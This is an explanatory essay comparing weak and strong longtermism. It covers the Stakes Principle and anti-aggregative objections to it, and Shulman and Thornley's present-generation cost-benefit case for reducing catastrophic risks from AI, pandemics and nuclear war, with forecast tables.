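The weak and strong theses can lead to different decisions. In an invented example, a government can spend its next $1 million either on hospitals, where it will save one life, or on reducing the risk of human extinction. Each time the budget for risk reduction grows tenfold, the next $1 million spent on it achieves a tenth as much.

One minister is a strong longtermist who counts far-future benefits in full. Another is a weak longtermist who thinks the government has special duties to its present citizens, and so gives far-future benefits 1% of that weight. The table shows these benefits in units worth as much as saving one life today. It leaves out the added protection for people alive today.

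| Annual budget for risk reduction | Far-future benefit of the next $1 million, at full weight | The same benefit at 1% weight | Lives saved by $1 million for hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

When the budget for reducing risk is $1 billion, both ministers want to increase it, so nobody could tell from their votes which thesis each holds. At $10 billion, the weak longtermist sees no advantage in spending more. At $100 billion, she would move money back to hospitals, while the strong longtermist would still want to increase the budget. He would stop only at $1 trillion, where the next $1 million spent on the far future is worth exactly one life.

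The 1% weight was arbitrary, and the weak thesis does not supply a better one. With a weight of 10%, the weak longtermist would stop at $100 billion instead of $10 billion. She could call the future a key priority in either case, so the thesis alone does not determine the budget.

The strong longtermist's answer also depends on the assumed numbers. If the far-future benefit at $1 billion were 10 units instead of 1,000, he too would stop at $10 billion. In the example, the benefit ratio falls from 1,000 to 10 as the budget grows to $100 billion, and it reaches 1 at $1 trillion, where strong longtermism would no longer be true of this government's choice.

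Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that they "aren't sure" their thesis would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the most valuable long-term projects. They claim only that the world is far below the best level of such spending. Strong longtermism, as they defend it, could therefore stop being true if enough people acted on it.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney examine this possibility in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They contrast two forms of strong longtermism, assume for both that the standard argument about risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons is correct, and ask how much more follows from it.

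Minimal longtermism is the view that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important to put significantly more resources into reducing these risks. It applies to philanthropists, talented people choosing careers, and some policymakers. Expansive longtermism goes further in three respects:

- There are many very different ways to greatly improve the far future.
- Effects on the far future are the main thing that makes one option better than another in nearly every decision that nearly anyone makes.
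- Both claims will probably stay true for decades, even if people direct more than half of world GDP towards the far future.

A person can accept some of these additions and reject the others.

#### How many ways are there to improve the far future?

Greaves and Tarsney find the strongest case for projects that reduce technological risks, including indirect ones such as improving forecasting, strengthening health systems and preventing war between great powers. Beyond these, they think the most promising options are investing money for future philanthropists to spend and helping humanity to settle space.

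They are unconvinced by the argument for faster economic growth, because if welfare on Earth eventually reaches a ceiling, faster growth only gets us there sooner. They are also very uncertain about trying to change moral values permanently, because countless people have pushed values in competing directions for thousands of years and there is no obvious way to make an improvement last. They add that if reducing technological risk turned out to be the only effective method, talking about that risk would be more informative than talking about longtermism.

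#### How many decisions does the far future govern?

The standard argument concerns money and careers that could go to risk reduction. It does not cover decisions where that is not an option, such as how a transport minister spends a railway budget that cannot be diverted to AI safety, or what someone eats for breakfast.

The best argument for extending longtermism to such choices is that small decisions affect things that matter in the long run. A nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which might slightly change the prospects of civilisation. If the future is large enough, this tiny effect could outweigh the pleasure of a tastier breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney call the argument "suggestive but inconclusive". The argument might work if reducing existential risk is billions of times better than the best near-term spending. If reducing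 that risk is only ten or a hundred times better, the long-run effect of breakfast is probably too small to matter.

#### Would longtermism survive large investments?

Greaves and Tarsney give a simple model in which the world can spend money only on present consumption or on reducing existential risk. In both areas, doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar. They assume that the world currently spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its GDP, on reducing existential risk. Their benchmark is giving money to a person who lives on $500 a year, the amount everyone would have if the world shared out 4% of GDP equally. If an extra dollar for risk reduction is now *r* times as valuable as a dollar given to that person, the best division of world GDP is

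$$\frac{\text{share for risk reduction}}{\text{share for consumption}} = r\times\frac{0.00001}{0.04}=\frac{r}{4000}$$

If the ratio *r* is 10, the world should spend about 0.25% of GDP on risk reduction. If it is 1,000, the share rises to 20%, and if it is 10,000, to about 71%, which would leave each person roughly $3,571 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put *r* at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more. Longtermists may therefore disagree about whether the world should spend a small fraction of its GDP on risk reduction or most of it.

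Even a large share would not necessarily make life miserable. Greaves and Tarsney describe one future in which most people work in laboratories and counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and have little healthcare or entertainment. In another, the most direct projects soon bring diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and general prosperity. They find the first future somewhat less plausible, since its demands would probably lead to burnout and conflict.

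Greaves and Tarsney do not firmly conclude whether the minimal or the expansive form is more plausible, and say that they often lean in different directions from each other. But they judge the arguments for the expansive form much less robust. This helps to answer critics who fear that longtermism would take over every choice and every budget, because the standard argument does not establish that much. It does not answer critics who reject the standard argument itself. A minimal longtermist still believes that effects on the far future make AI safety far more valuable than bednets, the comparison Masrani objected to.

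### Is the weak thesis a truism?

One of Manheim's commenters took weak longtermism to mean only that "future people matter morally". Few people would deny that, so on this reading the thesis may be true only because it claims so little. MacAskill's other wording, that "we should do much more" to protect future generations, is a stronger claim. It would be false if the world already did enough, so evidence about spending and policy can count for or against it.

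Longtermists think the world does very little to protect the long-term future. Greaves and Tarsney's model uses a rough assumption of $1 billion a year in spending. According to another commenter on Manheim's post, Ord's suggested target in *The Precipice* is about 0.1% of GDP, a hundred times as much. Even if spending has grown tenfold since 2023, it is only a tenth of that target. Carl Shulman, who has devoted his career to reducing existential risk, put the world's current effort on refuges and seed vaults that could help survivors after a catastrophe at "~0". He thought longtermism justified at least modest sacrifices for them. Greaves and Tarsney also cite a 2017 finding that more than half of all countries lacked health systems meeting the minimum international standards for detecting and responding to epidemics.

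These figures show that governments do not act as if preventing existential catastrophe were a key priority, but not that they reject weak longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill name climate change and nuclear waste as exceptions to the general neglect of the distant future, so a government with an expensive climate policy could claim that it already treats future generations as a key priority. Longtermists could not use the thesis to refute that claim, because it sets no minimum level of spending. A government might also accept the thesis but doubt that the other dangers are real, or that money would reduce them.

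The disagreement with such a government would be about evidence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI fail, the case for longtermism may weaken too, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. Weak longtermism is close to a truism as a statement of values. To turn it into a reason to change a budget, longtermists need claims about particular risks and about what money can do to reduce them.

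## Defenders who keep the strong thesis or limit its demands

Greaves and MacAskill kept their case for strong longtermism in print after MacAskill began promoting the weaker view, and other writers have added new arguments for the strong version. Some longtermists hold that the far future matters enormously but deny that people alive today must make extreme sacrifices for it. If this limit follows from longtermism, critics have misjudged what the view demands. But if longtermists take the limit from other moral views, critics may be right about what the argument for longtermism implies and wrong only about what longtermists think people must do.

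### Recent defences of the strong thesis

MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) state the strong view with little hedging in *The moral case for long-term thinking*. They argue that longtermist efforts have large benefits and require comparatively small personal sacrifices, so "we are morally required to take up these efforts".

In their longer paper, Greaves and MacAskill are more cautious, particularly about tiny probabilities. Suppose we can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The expected number of lives saved by the gamble is

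$$10^{-12} \times 10^{18} = 10^{6}$$

The gamble is 1,000 times better than the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires such gambles however small the chance of success.

Greaves and MacAskill reply with an argument from Beckstead and Thomas. It starts with a modest benefit that is certain, then repeatedly makes the benefit slightly less likely and much larger. If every step is an improvement, the final long shot is better than the original certain benefit. Anyone who rejects the long shot must therefore reject some step, and so hold that a tiny loss of probability can outweigh any increase in the benefit, however large. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that avoiding fanaticism is not worth accepting this implication.

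Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the probabilities are small enough to worry a government. Cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet. On their cautious estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, ten times the cyclist's risk. A donor who gives $10,000 of that sum has only a one-in-10-billion chance. They admit that their case is less clear for individual donors, so someone who distrusts tiny probabilities might accept strong longtermism for public budgets and reject it for private donations.

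Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that uncertainty about the future is itself a reason to take enormous stakes seriously. When a model gives a tiny probability, the chance that the model is wrong may be far larger. Suppose a model puts the probability of a vast future at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and a 10% chance of a vast future if it is, the overall probability is about 0.1%, a million times the model's figure. This is a good reason not to dismiss a vast future with confidence. But a donor also needs to know whether her money can change the outcome, which Chappell's rule does not help her judge.

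### MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays

MacAskill has returned to large claims about the far future. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates "Surviving", the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value, from "Flourishing", the value of the future if humanity avoids one. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026) multiplies the two to approximate the expected value of the future.

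Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a future in which we survive is worth 10% of the best we could feasibly achieve. The expected value is then 8% of the best future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. With a 99% chance of survival and a future worth only 1% of the best, the second gain would be 9,801 times the first.

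These ratios compare complete solutions to two problems that nobody can completely solve. MacAskill thinks progress on flourishing is probably harder, so he claims only that the two problems are of roughly similar priority.

The essays' wording is sometimes bolder than the weak thesis of 2022. MacAskill suggests that helping to achieve a truly great future is a near-term priority, "or maybe even *the* priority". He also writes that "the key priority in the world today" is to move closer to what he calls viatopia, a society able to guide itself towards near-best outcomes. In 2022 he reserved the phrase "*the* key moral priority" for strong longtermism. But the essays mostly rank ways of improving the future against each other, and say little about how they compare with helping people now.

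MacAskill also says he is not claiming that we should always maximise the good, whatever the sacrifice or the means. He lists special obligations to people alive today among the other considerations, and notes that these generally favour work on survival. He now thinks more is at stake in the far future than he did before, but he has not revived the claim that we ought to put it first.

### The Stakes Principle

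Greaves and MacAskill must explain why neither side-constraints, such as rules against harming people, nor personal prerogatives block the step from the axiological thesis to the deontic one. They rely on what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle: when enough value is at stake, constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant in comparison, so we ought to do what is best. The 2021 version of their argument has four steps.

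1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. In those decisions, therefore, we ought to choose an option close to the best.
4. Together with the axiological thesis, this gives the deontic one.

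Greaves and MacAskill support the first step with familiar judgements. We should tell a lie if a friend's life depends on it, and in wartime people may lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries or stay with their families. The second step is easiest to accept for someone who has already decided how much to give, since she sacrifices little by choosing a different charity. It is less clear when she is still deciding how much to give, or when a society is dividing its budget. Greaves and MacAskill say that there may be a limit to the total sacrifice morality requires, but that rich societies and most people in them are nowhere near it.

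The 2021 premise is weaker than the principle Mogensen named. It allows an absolute ban on torture and an absolute permission to save one's own child. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their argument could justify atrocities such as the Reign of Terror in revolutionary France, because the rules against such acts may be absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. In the rare case where there is no other way, their denial would depend on the rules alone.

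*In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the premise "extremely modest" because moderate deontologists already let high stakes override even serious constraints. This helps establish the duty to improve the far future, but it weakens the reassurance about atrocities. If high enough stakes can override any constraint, a future of 10<sup>24</sup> people might do so, and only someone who treats a constraint as absolute can rule this out in principle.

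### Objections to the Stakes Principle

Mogensen tests the principle with a well-known case. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for its last hour. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers miss that hour. But each viewer's enjoyment has some value, so if the audience is large enough, continuing the broadcast seems to produce the better outcome.

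Mogensen uses a series of small steps to answer the objection that rescuing Jones is always the better outcome. Sparing a large group a pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than rescuing him, sparing a much larger group a slightly milder pain than that would be better still, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If "better than" carries over from step to step, sparing enough viewers that annoyance is better than rescuing Jones. Mogensen argues that "ought to do" does not carry over in the same way, so we can still have a duty to rescue him. The careful wording of the 2021 premise does not avoid the problem. Letting the match continue breaks no rule against harming people and requires no sacrifice from us, so the premise still implies that we should leave Jones where he is.

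Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, applies the objection to a case closer to longtermist projects. On anti-aggregative views, many weak claims cannot, at least in some cases, together outweigh one strong claim. Heikkinen imagines that Lisa must spend $1 million on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over several centuries. Anti-aggregative views imply that she should save the life, while the reasoning behind strong longtermism favours the foundation. As Heikkinen acknowledges, Greaves and MacAskill could reply that their 2021 thesis covers only unrestricted money.

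Suppose Sarah has $1 million to donate as she likes. She can give it to GiveDirectly, which would hand cash to about 1,000 very poor households, or to research on AI, which has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting a huge number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible anti-aggregative views favour GiveDirectly, because each household has a strong claim to a benefit it is certain to receive.

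Mogensen rejects the Stakes Principle but does not think aggregation is the central problem for longtermism. If one certain rescue always outranked any number of small chances, we would have to treat one dying patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Heikkinen agrees that this would be unacceptable, and so assumes in a footnote that the AI donation has a higher, but not overwhelmingly higher, expected value than GiveDirectly. That assumption greatly limits the example, because Greaves and MacAskill claim that, even for a small future, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets.

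Heikkinen's point about extinction does not depend on the assumption. Being brought into existence is plausibly a smaller benefit to a person than escaping extreme poverty. If so, preventing extinction resembles Lisa's foundation in providing moderate benefits to a vast number of people while others have stronger claims. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against anti-aggregative views, because almost every longtermist project offers either small benefits or small chances of large ones. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran also finds that longtermism conflicts with these views, and in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* argues that it is largely incompatible with contractualism, which judges actions by whether we can justify them to the individuals they affect.

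Greaves and MacAskill object that the anti-aggregative reply would rule out too many duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, yet may have had a duty to fight. The same is true of someone deciding whether to vote. They concede in a footnote that neither example involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, as a donor may do when she chooses AI safety over direct help.

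Mogensen's main objection concerns how our choices change who will be born. In one example, Hiroko has an infection that will cause any child she conceives now to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that waiting would be better, but finds it plausible that Hiroko has no duty to wait, since the blind child would not otherwise exist. If so, she may presumably make the same choice each time she faces it, and the total loss of value could grow without limit without ever creating a duty to wait. Projects that raise the average well-being of future generations also change who will be born, so on this view they could be enormously valuable without being obligatory.

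Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. Someone who accepts Mogensen's reasoning must therefore explain the duty to fight climate change without relying on future people's welfare. The forum defence of the principle suggests avoiding this dispute by holding that we can have decisive reason to do what is best even if it is not a duty. But this does not help against an anti-aggregative view that forbids the longtermist option.

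### The overshoot argument

Longtermists have also criticised the strong argument for demanding too much. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley contend that it "overshoots". They object to a policy based on the premise that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Thornley had co-written the 2021 chapter that called longtermist efforts morally required because they required comparatively little sacrifice from us.

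How far such a policy would go depends on the expected number of future people. With 10<sup>24</sup> expected future people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10<sup>12</sup> lives, more than 100 times the number of people alive today. With 10<sup>14</sup>, the same reduction is worth only 100 lives. A government that accepted the larger estimate and counted those lives in full would have reason to impose almost any burden on its citizens for a reduction in risk too small to detect.

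Shulman and Thornley describe what a government that followed strong longtermism might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even very small risks. It could build remote or underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Strict regulation might also delay cures for diseases. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it.

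Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against simply adding all future people to an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a government pays up to $1 million to save a life, and an advocate counts a quadrillion future people. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001% would then save 10 billion expected lives, and the government should be willing to pay $10 quadrillion for it, about 100 times the world's yearly output. Shulman and Thornley want governments to use standard cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count.

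### Ord's reply and the funding bar

Ord disagreed that longtermism goes too far. Some people may be moved by a partnership that stretches back 10,000 generations, and may not want theirs to be the generation that breaks it. Ord is inclined to count them as longtermists, and this motive doesn't require unlimited sacrifice.

He also defended the more common view that people matter equally whenever they live. Most of us believe that people matter equally regardless of race or birthplace, but we do not conclude that everyone must make vast sacrifices for strangers. A longtermist can likewise limit what morality demands of us and set even stricter limits on what we may force others to endure. Uncertainty between moral theories, respect for political pluralism and opposition to coercion could moderate the view further. Longtermists who draft policy can also consider what voters will accept.

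Ord pointed to his own spending targets as evidence. In *The Precipice*, he proposed a hundredfold increase to about 0.1% of world product, which is more than the world spends on ice cream. He suggested that 1% might be a good longer-term target. He thought this was not very different from Shulman and Thornley's proposal, since their $400 billion is about 2% of a year's American GDP.

In their rejoinder, Shulman and Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion covers ten years. The yearly cost is therefore about 0.2% of American GDP, compared with shares of 0.1% and 1% in Ord's first and second targets. They agreed that some longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but objected that a government cannot use those arguments to decide how much an intervention must reduce risk, per $1 billion of cost, to be worth funding.

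Ord's reply has a serious gap, because it does not help a finance minister who wants to honour the partnership of generations choose between spending 0.1%, 1% or 5% of GDP. The ice cream comparison only makes present spending look absurdly low. She could calculate a budget using the argument from the number of future people, but that argument is the most likely to produce a figure that is too high.

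### Where the limits come from

Ord is right that impartiality across time does not by itself require unlimited sacrifice. That would follow only if we ought always to do what is best, or if high enough stakes override every competing reason, and many longtermists accept neither claim. Caps on sacrifice, rules against coercion and special duties to fellow citizens come from other parts of morality rather than from impartiality, and someone who thinks the future hardly matters could accept all of them.

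Borrowing limits in this way is legitimate, since hardly anyone derives a whole morality from one principle, but it creates a difficulty for the deontic version of strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill need the stakes to be high enough to override an ordinary wish to spend money elsewhere, but not high enough to override serious rights. They draw this line by distinguishing minor from serious considerations. That distinction rests on common moral judgement, and the size of the future does not explain why the line falls where it does.

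Of the limits Ord lists, only feasibility can be derived from a strong longtermist's own aims. A programme that voters reject will not reduce risk for long, so even someone who cares only about the far future has reason to moderate her demands. She loses that reason if she no longer needs the voters' consent. Shulman and Thornley take that danger seriously, noting that people may fear that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" would use government to burden the present generation.

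Shulman and Thornley therefore ask longtermists to commit, as far as possible, to a policy based on citizens' own preferences, and to support laws that would hold them to it. They compare longtermists to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, stranded in a desert, whom a driver will rescue only if he can credibly promise to pay once he is safe. The present generation is in the driver's position, and has reason to cooperate only if longtermists will keep the bargain even when breaking it would benefit the far future. They also argue for the commitment on the simpler ground that longtermists ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

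## The cost-benefit case that counts only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, among others, argue that preventing catastrophes is worth the cost for the sake of people already alive. The argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk the money would remove, not on the size of the future population.

### Posner, Baum and Shulman

Richard Posner, an American judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to Parson's review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), Posner argued that asteroids, a disastrous chain reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism all deserve more attention than they receive.

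Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the roughly 6 billion people then alive. Mises Daily, a free-market publication, ridiculed the $600 trillion figure. American researchers at the time valued a life at about $7 million, 70 times Posner's figure per person. According to The Harvard Crimson, Posner used a lower value because the same research methods produce much lower values in poor countries and because people value their lives less as the risk of death becomes more remote. The philosopher Peter Singer called Posner's argument on the second point "bizarre".

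Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, discusses Posner's claim that some precautions are worthwhile even for someone who values only the present generation and the next. Baum accepts the argument from the far future but doubts that it motivates many people. In one study he cites, respondents discounted lives saved 20 years later by 25% a year, which means they valued one life today as much as about 87 lives in 20 years. Baum points out that nearly all the known threats could strike soon, except for remote dangers such as the gradual warming of the Sun. Many precautions also bring unrelated benefits, as when a policy that cuts greenhouse gas emissions improves public health. These points may persuade more people to act, but they don't establish how much a government should spend.

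Shulman put a dollar value on American lives in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises effective altruists on careers. US agencies were already willing to spend up to $4 million to save one citizen, so the death of all Americans would be a $1,300 trillion disaster. Nobody could pay that sum, which is about 40 times the country's yearly output, but multiplying it by a small probability gives a usable expected loss. In Shulman's example, an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in a million centuries, so the expected American loss is $1.3 billion a century, or $13 million a year. Counting only present lives therefore justifies modest spending on this threat. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, by contrast, future people supply nearly all the value of detecting asteroids.

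### Yglesias on values and evidence

Soon after MacAskill's book appeared, the journalist Matthew Yglesias gave a popular version of the argument in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. He noted that longtermists who worry about AI mostly fear that it will kill everyone within 20 to 40 years. That prediction is highly contentious, but anyone who believes it will want to prevent the disaster, whatever they think about the distant future.

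Yglesias imagines a charity worker studying bednets who discovers a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. She would need to persuade people that the parasite exists, but she wouldn't need to convert them to the philosophy that led her to study malaria. Yglesias thinks the dispute about AI is likewise about evidence, not about how much the long term matters.

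The cost-benefit case is a good answer to critics who think that concern about AI depends on unusual ethics. But it also means that longtermism adds little, since the conclusion depends on the prediction about AI. And it shows only that the danger would be important, not that reducing it is a better use of money than the alternatives. Eli Lifland, who tested arguments of this kind, concluded that one has to count future people to *prioritise* existential risk.

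Yglesias replied that talk of priorities is "a little bit fake", because most people soon run out of useful things to do about AI. He wrote about it occasionally, and more columns would only have bored his readers, but he could easily give 10% of his newsletter's subscription revenue to global health. He also said he had never seen anyone claim to need another $75 million to carry out a plan that would probably avert extinction. His point about priorities may hold for a columnist, but a government or a large foundation can fund work on both AI and global health and has to decide how much each should get.

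### The value of a statistical life

Shulman and Thornley want governments to make that decision with the same method they use for road safety and pollution. The method starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $700 to remove it. Together they would pay $7 million, and removing the hazard would save one life on average. The value of a statistical life is then $7 million, though this is not the price of any particular person's life.

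US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay. Shulman and Thornley use the US Department of Transportation's 2021 figures, which range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, with $11.8 million as the main estimate. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, says the federal government generally uses about $10 million.

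Agencies also discount future benefits, partly because money could earn a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer to have benefits sooner. At 7% a year, the highest rate US agencies use, a benefit ten years from now counts about half as much as the same benefit today, and a life saved in a century counts about 1/870 as much as one saved today. Standard cost-benefit analysis therefore rejects the longtermist premise that a benefit counts equally whenever it arrives. A programme that passes the test at this rate does so almost entirely because of its benefits over the next few decades.

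Economists infer these values from small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000, and the method is less reliable for large changes. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower each American's risk of death by about 5.5 in 10,000 over ten years, which is not far outside the usual range. A second difficulty, raised by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, is that the risk of one global disaster changes what people would pay to avert another. Shulman and Thornley lessen this problem by valuing a single package against three threats together.

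### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. They treat all three as global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They assume that the threats are independent, the risk is the same in every decade, and Americans are as likely to die as anyone else. Since the world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if such a catastrophe happened.

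| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a global catastrophe in 100 years | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| Risk in ten years | The constant rate that adds up to 17% over ten decades | 1.85% |
| Each American's risk of dying in one | 1.85% × 5/9 | About 1% |
| Assumed effect of the package | None given | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved, in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
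| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans already alive in 2025 | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |
| Cost of the package | $319.6 billion, rounded up | $400 billion |

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe this decade is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident. They put the package's benefit at $646 billion, including the benefit to children born between 2025 and 2035. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to people alive in 2025, so counting only those people lowers the benefit to $517 billion. The package passes a cost-benefit test on either figure.

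Biological threats account for almost all of the cost. Shulman and Thornley double the $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested for five years of pandemic preparedness. This money would pay for prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and safer laboratories. They add $122.4 billion for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would search rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. They also allow up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance, and up to $10 billion for nuclear measures such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. The package leaves out refuges for survivors, which would do little for most people alive today.

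Several of these choices make the package look less worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate, and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade but gets all the benefits at the end. They leave out foreign lives and the benefits of preventing smaller disasters. They also think the effect is better estimated at 0.5 points than 0.1, and using 0.5 would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits reach $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

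The margin is much thinner when benefits are measured by the value of a year of life in full health, as health economists often do. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1-point reduction at about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. If only 80% of that went to people now alive, the benefit would be about $330 billion, which is less than the rounded cost and only just above the unrounded one. At $50,000 a year, a figure that American researchers often cite but Shulman and Thornley consider outdated, the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, though they think many of its parts would still pass.

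A programme can also pass this test without being the cheapest way to save lives. If the package lowers the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000. Even with a 0.5-point effect, the package costs $16,000 per life, four times as much as bednets. This supports Lifland against Yglesias. The present-generation argument can justify government spending to reduce catastrophic risk, but on these figures a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible would do better to fund bednets.

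### How large must the effect be?

Shulman and Thornley do not calculate the smallest risk reduction that would justify the package's $400 billion cost, but it can be derived from their other inputs. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the break-even reduction is about 0.062 points. It rises to about 0.077 points if only Americans now alive are counted. The table shows what share of the total risk the package would have to remove to break even. These percentages are also derived from their inputs and do not appear in their paper.

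| Risk of a global catastrophe in ten years | Share the package must remove, counting everyone | Share it must remove, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | 3% | 4% |
| 1% | 6% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 62% | 77% |

On Ord's estimates, the package needs to prevent only about one in 30 catastrophes to be worth its cost. If the true risk is 0.1%, it needs to prevent more than half of them, and it is hard to believe that any list of policies could do that. If the risk is 0.05%, the package would not be worth its cost even if it prevented every catastrophe.

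To make the 0.1-point effect plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that differ in the things we are uncertain about in our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every 1,000 worlds, and call this "a low bar". But on their own estimate, only about 18 or 19 of those 1,000 worlds would have a catastrophe without the package, so it must prevent more than one in 20 of them. The illustration shows what the number means but gives no evidence that it is correct, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than they have room for.

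Other estimates of the cost of such a reduction vary widely. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the yearly cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01% at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. If that means 0.01 percentage points over a decade, the reduction would be worth about $11.7 billion a year to Americans on Shulman and Thornley's values, since extinction would kill everyone. It would therefore be well worth its cost at the bottom of the range, but would cost about 300 times its value at the top.

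### Forecasts of the risk

Ord's figures are judgements, and Shulman and Thornley present them as a starting point. Nobody can check them against past frequencies, because no event has killed 5 billion people. Researchers can study near-misses for nuclear war, but their estimates of the risk still differ widely. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at around 3% this century, below Ord's 5%. Luisa Rodriguez's summary of expert and superforecaster estimates gives 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or about 32% over a century. The death toll is also uncertain. Rodriguez expects famine to kill 5.5 billion people, but some scientists doubt that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet severely enough for that. Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than Rodriguez does, though he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths.

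A 2022 forecasting tournament provides an independent set of numbers. The organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute had more than 200 people spend four months estimating catastrophic risks, including experts on each danger and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the results, though its author had not checked the workings.

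| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| The same from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same from AI, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from AI, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

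Shulman and Thornley discuss a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. The forecasts cover a far smaller disaster, which kills 10% of humanity, and a larger one, extinction. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the forecast risk from all causes is about 1.2% a decade for the smaller disaster and 0.13% for extinction. The risk of losing at least 5 billion people should lie between the two. If five in every nine people died, the package would therefore have to remove between 5% and 48% of that risk. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion is still plausible near the bottom of this range but not near the top.

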